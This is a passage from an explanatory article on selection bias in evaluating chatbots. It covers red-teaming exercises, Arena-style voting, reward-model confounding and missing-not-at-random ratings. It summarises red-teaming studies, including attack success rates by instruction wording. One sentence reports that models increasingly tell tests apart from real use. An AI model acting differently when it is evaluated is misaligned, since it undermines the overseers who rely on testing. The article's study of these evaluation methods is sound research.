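| Gender or race bias, women | 2.1% | 3.7% | 1.2% | 25.5% |
| Racism | 1.7% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 16.2% |
| Personal and financial data | 0.8% | 3.2% | 12.7% | 0.2% |
| Help with malicious acts | 0.4% | 21.2% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Twelve other topics | 35.2% | 65.9% | 64.9% | 55.0% |
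| **Overlap with flagged conversations** | | **30%** | **45%** | **31%** |

The last row is a calculation from all 20 topics:

overlap = Σ min(pₖ, qₖ)

Here pₖ is the share of flagged conversations in topic k, and qₖ is the share of an exercise's conversations in that topic. For example, STAR's share for advice is smaller than the flagged share, so advice adds 1.3 points to STAR's overlap. Overlap ranges from 0%, when two samples have no topics in common, to 100%, when their topic proportions are identical.

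None of the exercises closely matches the users' complaints. Advice, image analysis and software, and the chatbot being unable to respond together make up 49% of the flagged conversations but at most 1.3% of any exercise, which alone limits the overlap to about 52%. People asked to make a chatbot misbehave evidently don't test it by asking for ordinary advice.

STAR's overlap is almost the same as Anthropic's, so assigning harms to red teamers did not bring the exercise closer to what users complained about, though it did change which harms got attention. The largest topic in Anthropic's conversations was help with malicious acts. In STAR, three topics about racism, demographic hate, and gender or race bias account for 51% of the conversations, compared with 6% of the flagged ones. The designers chose to focus on hate speech and stereotypes, and the red teamers followed their instructions.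 Weidinger and colleagues reasonably count this as a success, because they wanted to show that instructions can steer a red team. It also suggests that assigning harms replaces the raters' priorities with the designers', which may be just as far from the users'.

The table offers little evidence that STAR covered topics more evenly than the other exercises. Its three largest topics account for 56% of its conversations, compared with 52% for Anthropic and 43% for DEF CON. The researchers judged coverage by looking at the map, and their paper describes STAR as less clustered than the other exercises in one passage and about equally clustered in another.

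### How much weight the overlap can bear

Users choose which conversations to flag, and a user who wanted help with a crime and got it has no reason to complain. Malicious requests are therefore probably far more common, and more often successful, than the 0.4% suggests. Flags are better evidence of what annoys users than of what harms them or others. In statistical terms, users' judgements are missing not at random.

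The findings of a red team looking for rare and severe failures need not match users' complaints. Low overlap is a problem only when someone treats those findings as representative of how the system fails in general.

DEF CON's lead also depends partly on one topic, "Refusal, AI training", which accounts for 11 of its 45 points. Without that topic, the overlaps would be 34% for DEF CON, 27% for Anthropic and 30% for STAR. And a refusal means different things in the two samples. A user may flag a chatbot for refusing a reasonable request, but when a red teamer is trying to extract something harmful, a refusal usually means that the chatbot behaved well.

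The conversations also involved different models at different times, and Weidinger and colleagues warn that a model's style may have influenced where its conversations were placed on the map. Their red teamers could not upload documents, as users of some chatbots can, which may help explain why STAR has no conversations under image analysis and software. The overlaps also depend on the number of topics, because splitting a topic in two can lower an overlap but never raise it. The sorting seems sensible, at least in one case that can be checked against the DEF CON counts. About 9.5% of all DEF CON conversations belonged to a challenge called "Bad math", and 9.2% of those sampled were sorted into the topic that the reviewers named "Math".

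### From red teamers to instruction writers

In all three exercises, people typed to chatbots, but by 2026 much of this work was automated. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, collected 228 published exercises and methods, and in 190 of them (five-sixths) AI models or other software generated the attacks. This shows where researchers have put their effort, but not what share of all red teaming is automated, because "automated red-teaming" was one of the two search terms and companies don't publish everything they do.

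People also reuse test sets. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners, who wrote test prompts from scratch, adapted older collections, or drew on records of people's conversations with chatbots. The researchers concluded that practitioners' ideas of risk led them to overlook the context of use, the kind of interaction and who the user is. The paper lists Anthropic's 2022 data among four widely used collections. A developer who tests a new model on that data is looking for the harms that interested about 50 crowd workers, who showed little interest in code.

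Someone has to tell an automated attacker what to look for, even though it has no favourite subjects as a volunteer does. Feffer and colleagues tested how much the wording of those instructions matters. They took five sets of instructions from real exercises, including Anthropic's, and had an AI model rewrite each one to target harm to people's autonomy, physical harm or psychological harm, at three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. An automated attacker produced 100 attacks from each version and tried them on five models. Another AI model judged the 20,812 usable results.

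| Instructions | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |
| Broad target / intermediate / very specific | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |

The most specific instructions worked best for psychological harm, while broad ones worked best for the other two kinds of harm. The researchers estimated that a typical change in the kind of harm multiplies the odds of success by 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical change in the model under attack. If these estimates are right, two teams could reach different verdicts on the same system because they looked for different harms. However, both numbers are rough because the study covered only three kinds of harm and five models. The properties of the instructions in the first analysis also explain only about 6% of the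 variation in success.

The evidence on examples and definitions is weaker. The researchers compared instructions that happened to include them with instructions that didn't, rather than adding or removing them, and there were only five original sets of instructions. The experiment also involved no human red teamers, who might ignore a definition or get bored with an example.

Feffer and colleagues conclude that coverage is "largely a design decision, not a discovery". Their experiment supports this indirectly, since it measured how often attacks succeeded and not how many different harms they uncovered. A better argument is that if nobody asks for a certain harm, finding no cases of it isn't evidence that the system can't produce it. Feffer and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a success rate also publish the instructions, or at least describe them if the full text could help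 people misuse a model.

Even testing the right topics may no longer be enough. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable. Red teamers can therefore test a topic many times without seeing how the model handles it for ordinary users.

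### Opting out of distressing material

Organisers should hesitate to take away red teamers' freedom to avoid a topic, because the work can mean reading about abuse, violence and suicide for hours. Anthropic told its workers to stay within their own tolerance for risk and let them avoid any topic. The reviewers who labelled the conversations saw a preview of each one first and could skip it. STAR assigned its harms at random but still built in rest breaks and a way to opt out.

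These measures are humane, but they probably leave serious gaps, because the topics people most want to avoid are often those where a failure would do the most damage. Child abuse, self-harm and sexual exploitation were among the less common topics in Anthropic's sample. Workers may have avoided them, but they may also have been guided by the example topics in the instructions, or chosen insults because those come to mind more easily. The labels may also understate how often workers tried these topics, because the reviewers who labeled the conversations could skip upsetting ones.

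Anthropic's workers and reviewers seem to have been fairly comfortable. On a scale from 0 to 4, reviewers rated feeling upset at 0.31 on average and feeling attentive at 1.73. The survey was optional and drew 49 responses from 15 people, so these averages may leave out anyone who disliked the work enough to stop answering.

A study that gave participants much less choice of topic had a worse outcome. Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, asked people associated with South Korea's regional universities to make AI models produce stereotypes about their own group. The participants became good at it quickly after their first success, but their distress rose, they became more conscious of the stigma, and they thought less well of their group. Five of the 20 participants reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend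 follow-up support. Because the study was small and its task was very different from Anthropic's, comparing the two can't show how much protection the choice of topic gives. The study does suggest that the people who know a harm best may be hurt most by testing for it, which matters for any plan to match red teamers to harms by experience.

An organiser can assign harms and still let red teamers opt out. If a program draws a harm and the red teamer declines it, the organiser can record the refusal, offer the task to somebody who is willing and has support, or report that the harm went untested. If red teamers chose their own topics, there would be no refusals to record, and a harm that everybody avoided would look the same in the data as one that nobody had thought of.

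Automated attackers can take over only some of the unpleasant work. Feffer and colleagues had to read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm while checking the output of their simulations, and they warn that people who review automated attacks face much the same exposure as people who write attacks by hand. If those reviewers are allowed to skip what upsets them, some of the worst outputs the software finds will again go unread.

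## Chatbot users who pick what to ask and whether to vote

Arena is a public website that ranks AI models. Unlike red teamers, who are asked to break a chatbot, its visitors ask whatever they like and may just want an answer. Arena began as a student project at the University of California, Berkeley, and went by the names Chatbot Arena and LMArena until January 2026. AI companies care about its rankings and also use the site to try out models before release.

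### What the site decides and what visitors decide

In Arena's Battle Mode, a visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models and may vote for the better one. The site reveals the names only after the vote. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, follow-up prompts go to the same two models until the visitor votes, and then the site draws new ones. Votes affect the rankings only if cast while the names are hidden, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

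The site chooses the pair of models, while visitors choose whether to come, what to ask, how often to ask and whether to vote. As in Anthropic's red teaming, they don't know which models they will get, so the comparison is fair for the opening prompts they write.

Hiding the models' names gives less protection at the voting stage. Visitors read both replies before deciding whether to vote, so the replies can affect that decision.

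### Turning votes into a ranking

Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for ranking competitors from paired contests. The formula is the same as for a reward model, except that each AI model gets one score for everything it writes, where a reward model scores every reply separately:

P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B)

Here s_A and s_B are the scores of models A and B. The site's software fits these scores to the recorded votes in the same way that developers fit a reward model to preference data. If A beats B in 60% of votes and B beats C in 60%, each difference in score is about 0.41, and the formula predicts that A will beat C 69% of the time, even if no vote has compared A with C.

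A single score per model is convenient, but it averages over whatever visitors happened to ask. Suppose A wins 60% of votes on coding prompts and 40% on writing prompts, always against B. Its overall result depends on the mix:

| Coding prompts | Writing prompts | A's overall win rate | A's lead in chess-style points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 54% | +28 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
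| 30% | 70% | 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 40% = 46% | −28 |

The two models and each voter's preference are the same in every row. The last column uses the chess rating scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Arena's scores use a similar scale.

A 56-point swing is large for such rankings. In the sample output published with *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's open-source ranking code, four neighbouring models are within about 13 points of each other. Even if A won only 52.5% of coding votes and 47.5% of writing votes, a difference most users would barely notice, the same change of mix would move it by 14 points relative to B.

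### Conversations without a vote

In *$100M in eight months*, a June 2026 post, Arena's chief executive Anastasios Angelopoulos reported that the site had over 10 million visitors a month and had totaled more than 700 million conversations and 82 million votes. That is about 12 votes per 100 conversations, and since each vote belongs to one conversation, at least about 88% of conversations produced no vote.

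The share of people who could have voted but chose not to can't be calculated from these totals, and it may be well below 88%. In Direct Mode, visitors talk to a model of their choice and can't vote. In Side by Side mode, they pick both models, and their votes don't count towards the rankings, though the vote total may include them. A visitor can also vote several times in one Battle Mode conversation. If 600 million of the 700 million conversations had been in Direct Mode, and each of the others could produce only one vote, 82% of the people who could vote would have done so. If all 700 million had been battles, the figure would be 12%.

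The ranking is biased only if the people who abstain would have voted differently from those who do vote. Take 1,000 battles between models A and B in which visitors prefer each model's reply 500 times. Suppose A's good replies tend to be impressive, such as a game that works first time, while B's tend to be careful answers that avoid a mistake. If visitors vote in 15% of the battles where they prefer A and 10% of those where they prefer B, A will win 75 votes to 50. That 60% win rate gives A a lead of 70 points, even though the two models are equally popular. If visitors behave this way within every topic, the votes are missing not at random, and sorting them by topic won't remove the bias.

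Arena can investigate this more easily than most organisers of volunteers can, because its computers also handle the battles that end without a vote. It could check whether some pairs of models draw fewer votes than others, or urge a random sample of non-voters to vote.

But pressing people to choose can produce answers that reflect no real preference. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites sixty years of survey research in which people without an opinion gave answers anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. In a 1964 study, people answered the same policy questions months apart, and on many issues their two sets of answers had almost no correlation. If visitors skip the vote because they see no difference between the replies, making them choose would mostly add noise. Skipped votes do the most harm when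 the visitors do have a preference.

### Arena's case for real use

The site's founders knew that visitors select themselves, and they saw this as a strength. In a 2024 policy, LMSYS, the group then behind Chatbot Arena, wrote that the platform's openness would attract people who "accurately reflect the broader set of LLM users and real use cases". It also pointed out that most tests of language models use fixed questions, which may have leaked into the models' training data. New prompts from real people avoid that problem, and visitors ask many things that a panel of experts writing test questions would probably never think of.

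The claim about who comes is harder to accept. LMSYS presented it as a belief, and openness doesn't ensure that it is true. People who visit a website for comparing AI models are probably more interested in AI than people who use a chatbot built into their phone. Arena also advises visitors to leave out sensitive information, because it may share their conversations with researchers and AI companies. This sensible advice discourages some real uses of chatbots, such as asking about blood tests or an unsigned contract.

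The site may influence the mix of prompts in smaller ways. In November 2026, Arena's home page offered visitors six suggestions for things to build with code, including a landing page, a dashboard, a browser game and an online shop.

Arena tells visitors that more votes make the leaderboard "more reliable and representative". More votes make the scores vary less by chance, but they make the leaderboard more representative only if they fill gaps that earlier votes left. Angelopoulos compares voting on the site to democracy, "because voting is the mechanism that allows us to represent people". But an election gives one vote to each person on a list of eligible voters, while Arena invites people to vote as often as they like.

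A more practical reply is that nobody has to rely on the overall score. The site publishes separate rankings for text, web development, search, documents, images and video, among others. Latent Space, a podcast that interviewed Arena's chief executive, reported plans for rankings by occupation, including medicine, law and finance. The categories do have different winners. According to Codesota's *The Arena Ledger*, an outside tally from March 2026, Anthropic led in text, code, documents and search, and Google led in vision and in generating images and video. (Some of that contrast is trivial, since a model that can't make videos can't win a contest in making them.)

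Rankings by category address the prompt-mix problem well. A company whose staff mostly write can take the 60% and 40% from the example, apply its own 30:70 mix and find that B suits it better. This is reweighting by topic, with the reader supplying the target population. It doesn't account for who voted within each category. A ranking for medicine would reflect the preferences of whoever asks Arena medical questions, and if they are mainly students revising for exams, a hospital might learn little from it.

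Arena also adjusts for style, since voters may prefer a reply for its length or formatting. The usual way to do this is to add a term to the formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + γ(x_A − x_B))

The variable x is a feature of the reply, such as its length, and γ is how much voters reward that feature across all the models. If longer replies tend to win whichever model writes them, γ accounts for that advantage, and the models' scores reflect the rest. This helps when voters reward padding, but some people want detailed answers, and the adjustment removes part of that preference too. It corrects only for features of the replies, not for who votes or what they ask about.

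### A French public service with the same gaps

The French government runs a similar site, described in *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026). The Ministry of Culture and the state's digital directorate opened it in October 2024, mainly because companies and researchers had little preference data in French. By February 2026 it had collected over 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes, and about 89% of the prompts were in French. Visitors need no account and are not paid. They mostly write their own prompts, and use the site's suggestions for less than 6% of queries. If Arena's visitors behave similarly, its home page probably has only a small effect on what they ask.

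Science and technology accounted for 18% of the topic labels on compar:IA prompts, education for 14%, and law and health for about 3% each. Termignon and colleagues suspect that the site's popularity in schools and universities explains some of this. They also think that people avoid work-related and confidential questions because the government may publish any prompt. A filter then removes the roughly 5% of conversations that seem to contain personal data, and it probably removes health and family matters more often than science questions.

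Most compar:IA users could soon be students. The site had about 300,000 visitors in its first 16 months. Pix, a French online platform for teaching and certifying digital skills, has since added compar:IA to its course on AI, and the team expects more than 1.5 million students to use it through the course in 2026. If they vote in large numbers, models that are good at explaining homework could climb the French ranking without having improved.

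The team would have trouble detecting such a shift because it doesn't record visitors' age, education or occupation. Termignon and colleagues say this rules out weighting the votes to correct for an unbalanced population, and they call the ranking "indicative rather than definitive". The team left these questions out to protect privacy and avoid putting people off. Organisers who want many volunteers have good reason to ask them few questions, but then lack the information needed to correct the results.

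They also note that people on a comparison site may write short, simple prompts to test the models, whereas elsewhere they would be trying to get something done. Weighting would not solve this problem, because even a perfectly representative sample of the French public could behave differently on compar:IA than with an ordinary chatbot.

### Recruiting the people and leaving them the topic

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by recruiting and paying their raters. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people born in 75 countries and 21 models. The participants included samples meant to match the British and American populations, and each person first answered questions about their background and values. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) presents HUMAINE, a ranking of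 language models by the research recruitment company Prolific, based on the preferences of 23,404 people in the UK and the US.

| | Arena and compar:IA | PRISM | HUMAINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | Anyone who visits | Paid recruits | Paid recruits |
| Topic | Free choice | Free choice, within three types of conversation | Free choice |
| Models per opening prompt | Two | Up to four | Two |
| Judgement | Optional vote | Scores from 1 to 100, as part of the job | Choice or tie, as part of the job |

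PRISM's participants were asked for two conversations about anything at all, two about something important to them, and two about something on which people in their community disagree. Kirk and colleagues used software to sort the opening prompts into topics. About 70% fell into 22 topics, and the rest didn't fit any of them. To see who raised what, the researchers computed

over-representation = (group's share of the prompts on a topic) ÷ (group's share expected from its size)

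If a group was expected to write 20% of the prompts about religion but wrote 30%, the ratio is 1.5. The paper also estimated how gender, age, ethnicity, religion, region of birth and conversation type each affected the chance that someone raised a topic.

The type of conversation clearly affected what people talked about. Who they were also mattered for some topics, but each topic drew prompts from a wide range of people. This suggests that a few words of instruction can change which topics a panel covers without changing the raters. However, two-thirds of the conversations were supposed to be about values or controversies, so the overall mix of topics is weak evidence of what the same people would ask a chatbot at home.

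Paying people to rate also raises the concern that some ratings don't reflect real preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues examined pairs of very similar prompts that the same person had judged in PRISM. In about 20% of these pairs, the person's scores differed by at least 15 points, and the average gap in those cases was 34 points. Some of those gaps may be reasonable, because similar prompts can receive replies of different quality. Scores in the other 80% of pairs were fairly consistent, so most ratings probably reflect some real preference.

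HUMAINE let participants choose their topic and required at least three exchanges before they gave a verdict. Participants could also call a tie, which they did in 10% of cases when choosing an overall winner but in 65% when judging trust, ethics and safety. In most of those conversations, people evidently found no reason to trust one model more than the other. Few people who pick their own topic will choose one that tests a chatbot's ethics, so letting them choose may be a poor way to measure safety, even with a representative panel.

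Petrova and colleagues weighted the results to match census figures. For each group, they then calculated the average number of places by which a model's rank differed from its overall rank among 28 models.

| Groups defined by | Average shift in rank |
|---|---|
| Age | 2.8 places |
| Politics | 1.5 places |
| Ethnicity | 1.3 places |

The rankings varied mostly with age. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people over 55, it came fifth in the US and tenth in the UK. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older people and was first overall, with a 96% probability of being the best of the 28 models. A site whose visitors were mostly young could therefore have ranked a different model first. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) also found large differences between groups in Arena's own data, measured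 as the chance that two groups of voters prefer different models from the same pair.

Some of the changes in rank in HUMAINE must be due to chance, since many lower-ranked models had nearly equal scores and could easily swap places. But chance would presumably affect all three comparisons, so it doesn't explain well why age mattered about twice as much as politics or ethnicity.

The average shifts don't show whether older and younger people want different things from the same reply, because the two groups may also have asked about different things. If younger participants asked for more help with code and older ones for more advice about gardening, the rankings could differ by age even if everyone had the same taste. Census weights adjust the proportion of older people in the panel but not the topics they chose. To separate taste from topic, Prolific would have to show the same prompts and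 replies to people of all ages.

### When the people who ask are the only judges

A ranking can be useful even if it describes only the people who voted. A reward model has to predict preferences for prompts and people outside its training data, so a correlation between what users ask about and which replies they prefer is a bigger problem for it. In many systems, as on Arena, the same user writes the question and picks between two replies. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call the resulting problem confounding, because a hidden trait of the user influences both the question and the choice of reply.

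Suppose a chatbot's medical experts ask about niche topics and like jargon. They supply 90% of the judgements on medical prompts and prefer a technical reply to a plain one 80% of the time. Other people supply the remaining 10% and prefer the technical reply 30% of the time. The data will then show a preference for technical replies of 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75%. A reward model trained only on the text and the votes will learn to score technical replies to medical prompts about 1.1 points higher than plain ones. If the developer then puts the chatbot into an app for patients with the same preferences as the non-experts, 70% of them will prefer the plain replies it has been trained to avoid.

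If the data record who each rater was, the developer can give laypeople's judgements more weight. This is impossible if no laypeople asked medical questions. Everybody might want technical answers to medical questions, or experts might want technical answers to everything, and the data would fit both explanations equally well. Only the first implies that patients want technical answers.

The experiment with helpfulness and harmlessness raters shows how much mixing it takes to avoid this. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar varied the share of training examples in which raters judged the kind of prompt that matched their goal. In the table, "familiar" means new examples of these matched pairings, and "unfamiliar" means that raters judged the kind of prompt that matched the other goal. The basic model receives the rater's goal as an extra input. The adversarial model makes separate predictions for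 each goal, and its training also penalises it for keeping information that reveals the kind of prompt.

| Usual pairings in training data | Basic, familiar | Basic, unfamiliar | Adversarial, familiar | Adversarial, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 64.1% | 54.9% | 68.4% | 53.5% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 55.9% | 68.4% | 58.9% |
| 70% | 62.5% | 58.4% | 67.6% | 62.3% |
| 50% | 60.9% | 60.0% | 66.3% | 63.7% |

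When every example followed the usual pattern, the more sophisticated model was no better than the basic one on unfamiliar pairings. When a tenth of the examples broke that pattern, its accuracy on those pairings rose by more than five points, while the basic model's rose by only one. Better statistical methods still need some variety in the data, though a little can be enough for them to help.

Both models scored higher on familiar pairings when the training data were badly mixed than when they were evenly mixed. This can mislead a developer who collects votes from users, sets some aside and tests the reward model on them, because that test measures accuracy only on familiar pairings. The data with the worst confounding would look slightly better than the evenly mixed data, and the failure would appear only when different people started asking the questions.

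These exact figures may not carry over to commercial systems, since the reward models were small networks added to an existing language model. Companies rarely know their users' goals, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking people to explain their choices or using background information about them. They also suggest generating pairs of replies that differ in only one respect, such as length.

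They regard randomly allocating prompts and replies across a representative population as the gold standard. On a site like Arena, this would mean asking some visitors to judge replies to a stranger's prompt. It would break the link between the topics people choose and the replies they prefer, but visitors would have to guess what the stranger wanted. A layperson comparing two answers about drug interactions can say which is easier to follow but may have no idea which is correct.

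## Music listeners and app users who pick what to rate

Yahoo's internet radio service, LaunchCast, let listeners rate the song that was playing from one to five stars and used their ratings to decide what to play next. In 2006, Yahoo also asked some of these listeners to rate songs drawn at random, as *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2007) describes. People are seldom asked to rate items they didn't choose, and few datasets contain both kinds of rating from the same people.

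### Ten random songs

Over three weeks, 35,786 people in the US followed a link in the LaunchCast player to a survey. Each received ten random songs from a pool of 1,000 and could play a 30-second clip before rating each one. The researchers had drawn the pool at random from songs with at least 500 ratings, which excluded very obscure songs. They mostly analysed the 5,400 participants who had already rated at least ten songs during ordinary listening. Participants had volunteered, so they were not a random sample of listeners.

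Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer for random songs than for songs people chose to rate. The survey setting doesn't seem to have made people harsher, since in about 1,700 cases someone had rated the same song both in the survey and by choice, and the two ratings generally agreed well.

The survey also asked people how often they rate a song they hear, depending on how much they like it. About 65% said their opinion of a song affects whether they rate it. Separately, Marlin and colleagues estimated how likely listeners are to rate a song at each star level by comparing ratings of songs that listeners chose with ratings of songs picked at random. The table matches the survey's five labels to the five stars.

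| Opinion of the song | Listeners who said they rate such songs "very often" | Estimated chance that a listener had rated such a song |
|---|---|---|
| Hate (1 star) | 78% | 1.4% |
| Don't like (2) | 64% | 1.1% |
| Neutral (3) | 37% | 2.7% |
| Like (4) | 73% | 6.3% |
| Love (5) | 94% | 22.5% |

Listeners say they rate songs they hate almost as readily as songs they love. Yet they were 16 times as likely to have rated a five-star song as a one-star song. The survey asked about songs people hear, and a station that adapts to its listeners rarely plays them songs they hate. Much of the selection therefore probably happened before listeners decided whether to rate, though some may also have overestimated how often they rate.

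According to *Matrix Completion under Low-Rank Missing Mechanism* (2018), listeners in the Yahoo data had rated only about 2.4% of possible listener-song pairs. Together with the 22.5% in the table, this implies that five-star ratings were about nine times as common among the chosen ratings as among the random ones.

### Good predictions for the wrong songs

A music service collects ratings to predict what people will think of songs they haven't rated. As with reward models, testing the predictions on a hidden portion of the same ratings can mislead and even favour a bad model.

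Suppose a listener's opinions of 1,000 songs are spread evenly, with 200 songs at each star level. With the probabilities in the table, this person would rate about 68 songs and give 45 of them five stars. Two crude models would then have these average errors, in stars:

| Model's prediction | Error on the 68 rated songs | Error on all 1,000 songs |
|---|---|---|
| Always five stars | 0.6 | 2.0 |
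| Always three stars | 1.6 | 1.2 |

A developer who tested only on rated songs would pick the model that always predicts five stars. Real models are more sophisticated, but they are trained on ratings with the same bias toward high scores, and the ratings held out for testing share that bias. Marlin (2009) explained in a conference talk that the biases in training and testing "cancel out", so the usual test doesn't show the problem.

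In *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data*, Marlin and Zemel (2009) trained five models on ratings of songs that listeners had chosen to rate, then tested each model on both chosen and randomly selected songs. A model that ignored selection predicted ratings of the chosen songs best. On the random songs, the two models that let the chance of a rating depend on the number of stars were clearly better. Marlin and Zemel consider the random test more relevant because a recommender has to predict ratings for songs the listener hasn't rated. That seems right for recommendations, although a station that only wanted to predict ratings of songs it already plays might prefer the test on chosen songs.

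*Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data* (2024) found that models trained and tested on Yahoo's ratings of random songs had smaller errors than models trained and tested on ratings of songs users chose, despite having far less data. The difficulty therefore seems to come from training on one kind of rating and predicting the other, rather than from random songs being harder to predict.

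The 2007 experiments give an idea of how much ignoring selection can increase prediction error. A model trained on about 218,000 ratings of songs that listeners chose to rate missed the random ratings by 1.21 stars on average. When Marlin and colleagues gave a similar model the five selection probabilities from the table, the error fell to 0.71. They had estimated those probabilities using random ratings from just 400 other listeners.

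They also tried adjusting the probabilities while training the model on the chosen ratings. This still beat ignoring selection, but the result was far from 0.71. The model tended to predict that almost every missing rating was two stars, which fitted the chosen ratings well. As with any data missing not at random, no one could tell from the chosen ratings alone that this was wrong.

### Reweighting a model's errors

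Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, used a simpler method. They applied reweighting, as in the example of a thousand chatbot outputs, to the model's prediction errors. For the Yahoo data, it worked like this:

1. They set aside 5% of the random ratings, about 2,700, to learn how common each star level is when listeners don't choose the songs.
2. They estimated the selection probability for each star level r with Bayes' rule:

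   P(rated | r stars) = P(r stars | rated) × P(rated) ÷ P(r stars)

Schnabel and colleagues estimated how likely listeners were to record an opinion, depending on how many stars they would give the song. If five-star ratings make up 30% of the ratings listeners chose to give and 3% of those in a random sample, and listeners rate 2% of all songs, the probability that a five-star opinion is recorded is 0.30 × 2% ÷ 0.03 = 20%. They then trained a standard recommender, which describes each listener and each song with a short list of numbers and predicts a high rating when the two lists match. Training normally minimises the squared errors on the chosen ratings, but they first divided each squared error by its selection probability, so that mistakes on rarely recorded opinions counted for more. They tested the recommender on the 95% of random ratings they had not used to estimate the probabilities.

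Reweighting cut the mean squared error on random songs from 1.891 to 0.989, and the average absolute error from 1.15 stars to 0.81. Part of this gain may come from learning that people give most random songs few stars. But the unweighted model could not have learned that from ratings of songs users chose to rate, however many it had.

The gain was smaller in a second experiment, in which 290 Mechanical Turk workers shopped for a coat in a mock online store. Each rated 24 coats they had looked at and 16 random ones. This time the researchers estimated the selection probabilities from details such as the shopper's age and the coat's colour, without using any random ratings. The mean squared error fell by 9%, compared with 48% for the songs. The experiments differ in too many ways to show how much of that gap is due to estimating the probabilities without random ratings.

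Reweighted estimates become even less stable when selections are very rare. Suppose 100 opinions each have a 1% chance of being recorded. Each recorded opinion counts as 100, and on average one is recorded. There is a 37% chance that none is, and the estimate then leaves out the whole group. There is also a 26% chance that two or more are, and the group then counts at least twice as much as it should. In the Yahoo data, the share of listeners who had rated a song ranged from 0.4% to 36%. If the weights followed those shares, one rating of the least-rated song would count as much as 84 ratings of the most-rated one.

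Dividing by the total of the weights usually reduces these jumps but adds a small bias. Based on the mathematics in Schnabel and colleagues' paper, deliberately overestimating the smallest probabilities may also help, since a little bias may be less harmful than a lot of instability.

In their simulations with film ratings, reweighted measures of accuracy were never worse than unweighted ones, even when the probabilities were poorly estimated. But the simulated viewers chose which films to rate based only on how many stars they would give, as the estimation method assumes, while real users also choose for other reasons.

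### Thumbs that nobody clicks

AI assistants collect ratings much as LaunchCast did, with a button next to each item. Several recent studies count how often people use these buttons. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from 372 developers using an internal coding assistant at Google. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a project involving Tencent, sampled 40,000 sessions with a popular Chinese assistant. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) covers Asta, which writes reports on scientific questions, and *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) covers a website where an AI model comments on people's papers. The table also includes the hearts in Meta's chatbot.

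| Product | Button | How often people use it |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's chatbot | Heart | 0.1% of messages |
| Chinese assistant | Dislike | 0.16% of sessions |
| Google's coding assistant | Thumbs up or down | 0.6% of turns |
| Asta | Thumbs up or down | Under 2% of reports |
| AI paper reviewer | Vote up or down | 2.5% of comments |

The rows use different units, since a session can contain many replies, but all the rates are tiny. None of these studies asked the same users to rate random replies, so the evidence about unrated replies is indirect.

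Most dissatisfied users apparently don't click dislike. In the Chinese sample, Hong and colleagues found 65 dislikes, but 199 complaints typed into the chat and 187 dismissals. They also counted 10,337 repeated questions and 4,773 rephrased ones as negative signals. Some users may have had other reasons to ask again, but the complaints and dismissals alone outnumber the dislikes about six to one. The sample is itself selective, because the users had opted in to sharing their logs and the researchers removed sexual, violent and other harmful conversations.

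At Google, software classified about 7% of turns, or roughly 2,500, as expressing negative feelings about the assistant's previous reply. Developers rated only about 200 turns in total. Even if every rating had been a thumbs-down on a reply that drew negative feelings, more than 90% of such replies would have gone unrated. Human readers agreed with the software in 75% of the cases they checked, so the 7% is approximate.

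People also rate some kinds of reply more than others. Han and colleagues found that hearts in Meta's chatbot are concentrated in emotional bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and that people often use a heart to end a conversation warmly. Serious faults may be especially likely to go unrated. In usability tests for *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), some participants who faced a potentially harmful reply or a technical fault skipped the thumbs and looked for another way to report it. Some products have a separate route for legal complaints, so a team that analyses only thumbs could miss the failures it most needs to know about.

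### How good is a system with 59% thumbs-up?

Users of the AI paper reviewer voted for 407 comments and against 283, so 59% of the votes were positive. That result is possible whether half or 90% of all the comments were satisfactory. In the first case, satisfied users must have been 1.4 times as likely to vote as dissatisfied ones. In the second, dissatisfied users must have been about six times as likely to vote as satisfied ones.

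Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, tested whether statistical methods can correct for users choosing what to rate. They took about 10,000 AI replies that GPT-4 had already scored, of which 62.5% counted as satisfactory, and simulated users who rated replies on some topics more often than others. Within each topic, these users were also up to ten times as likely to rate a bad reply as a good one.

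| Method | Estimated share of satisfactory replies |
|---|---|
| Raw ratings | 26.2% |
| Reweighting by topic | 37.9% |
| Model with assumptions about who rates | 54.8% (plausible range 38% to 72%) |
| True value | 62.5% |

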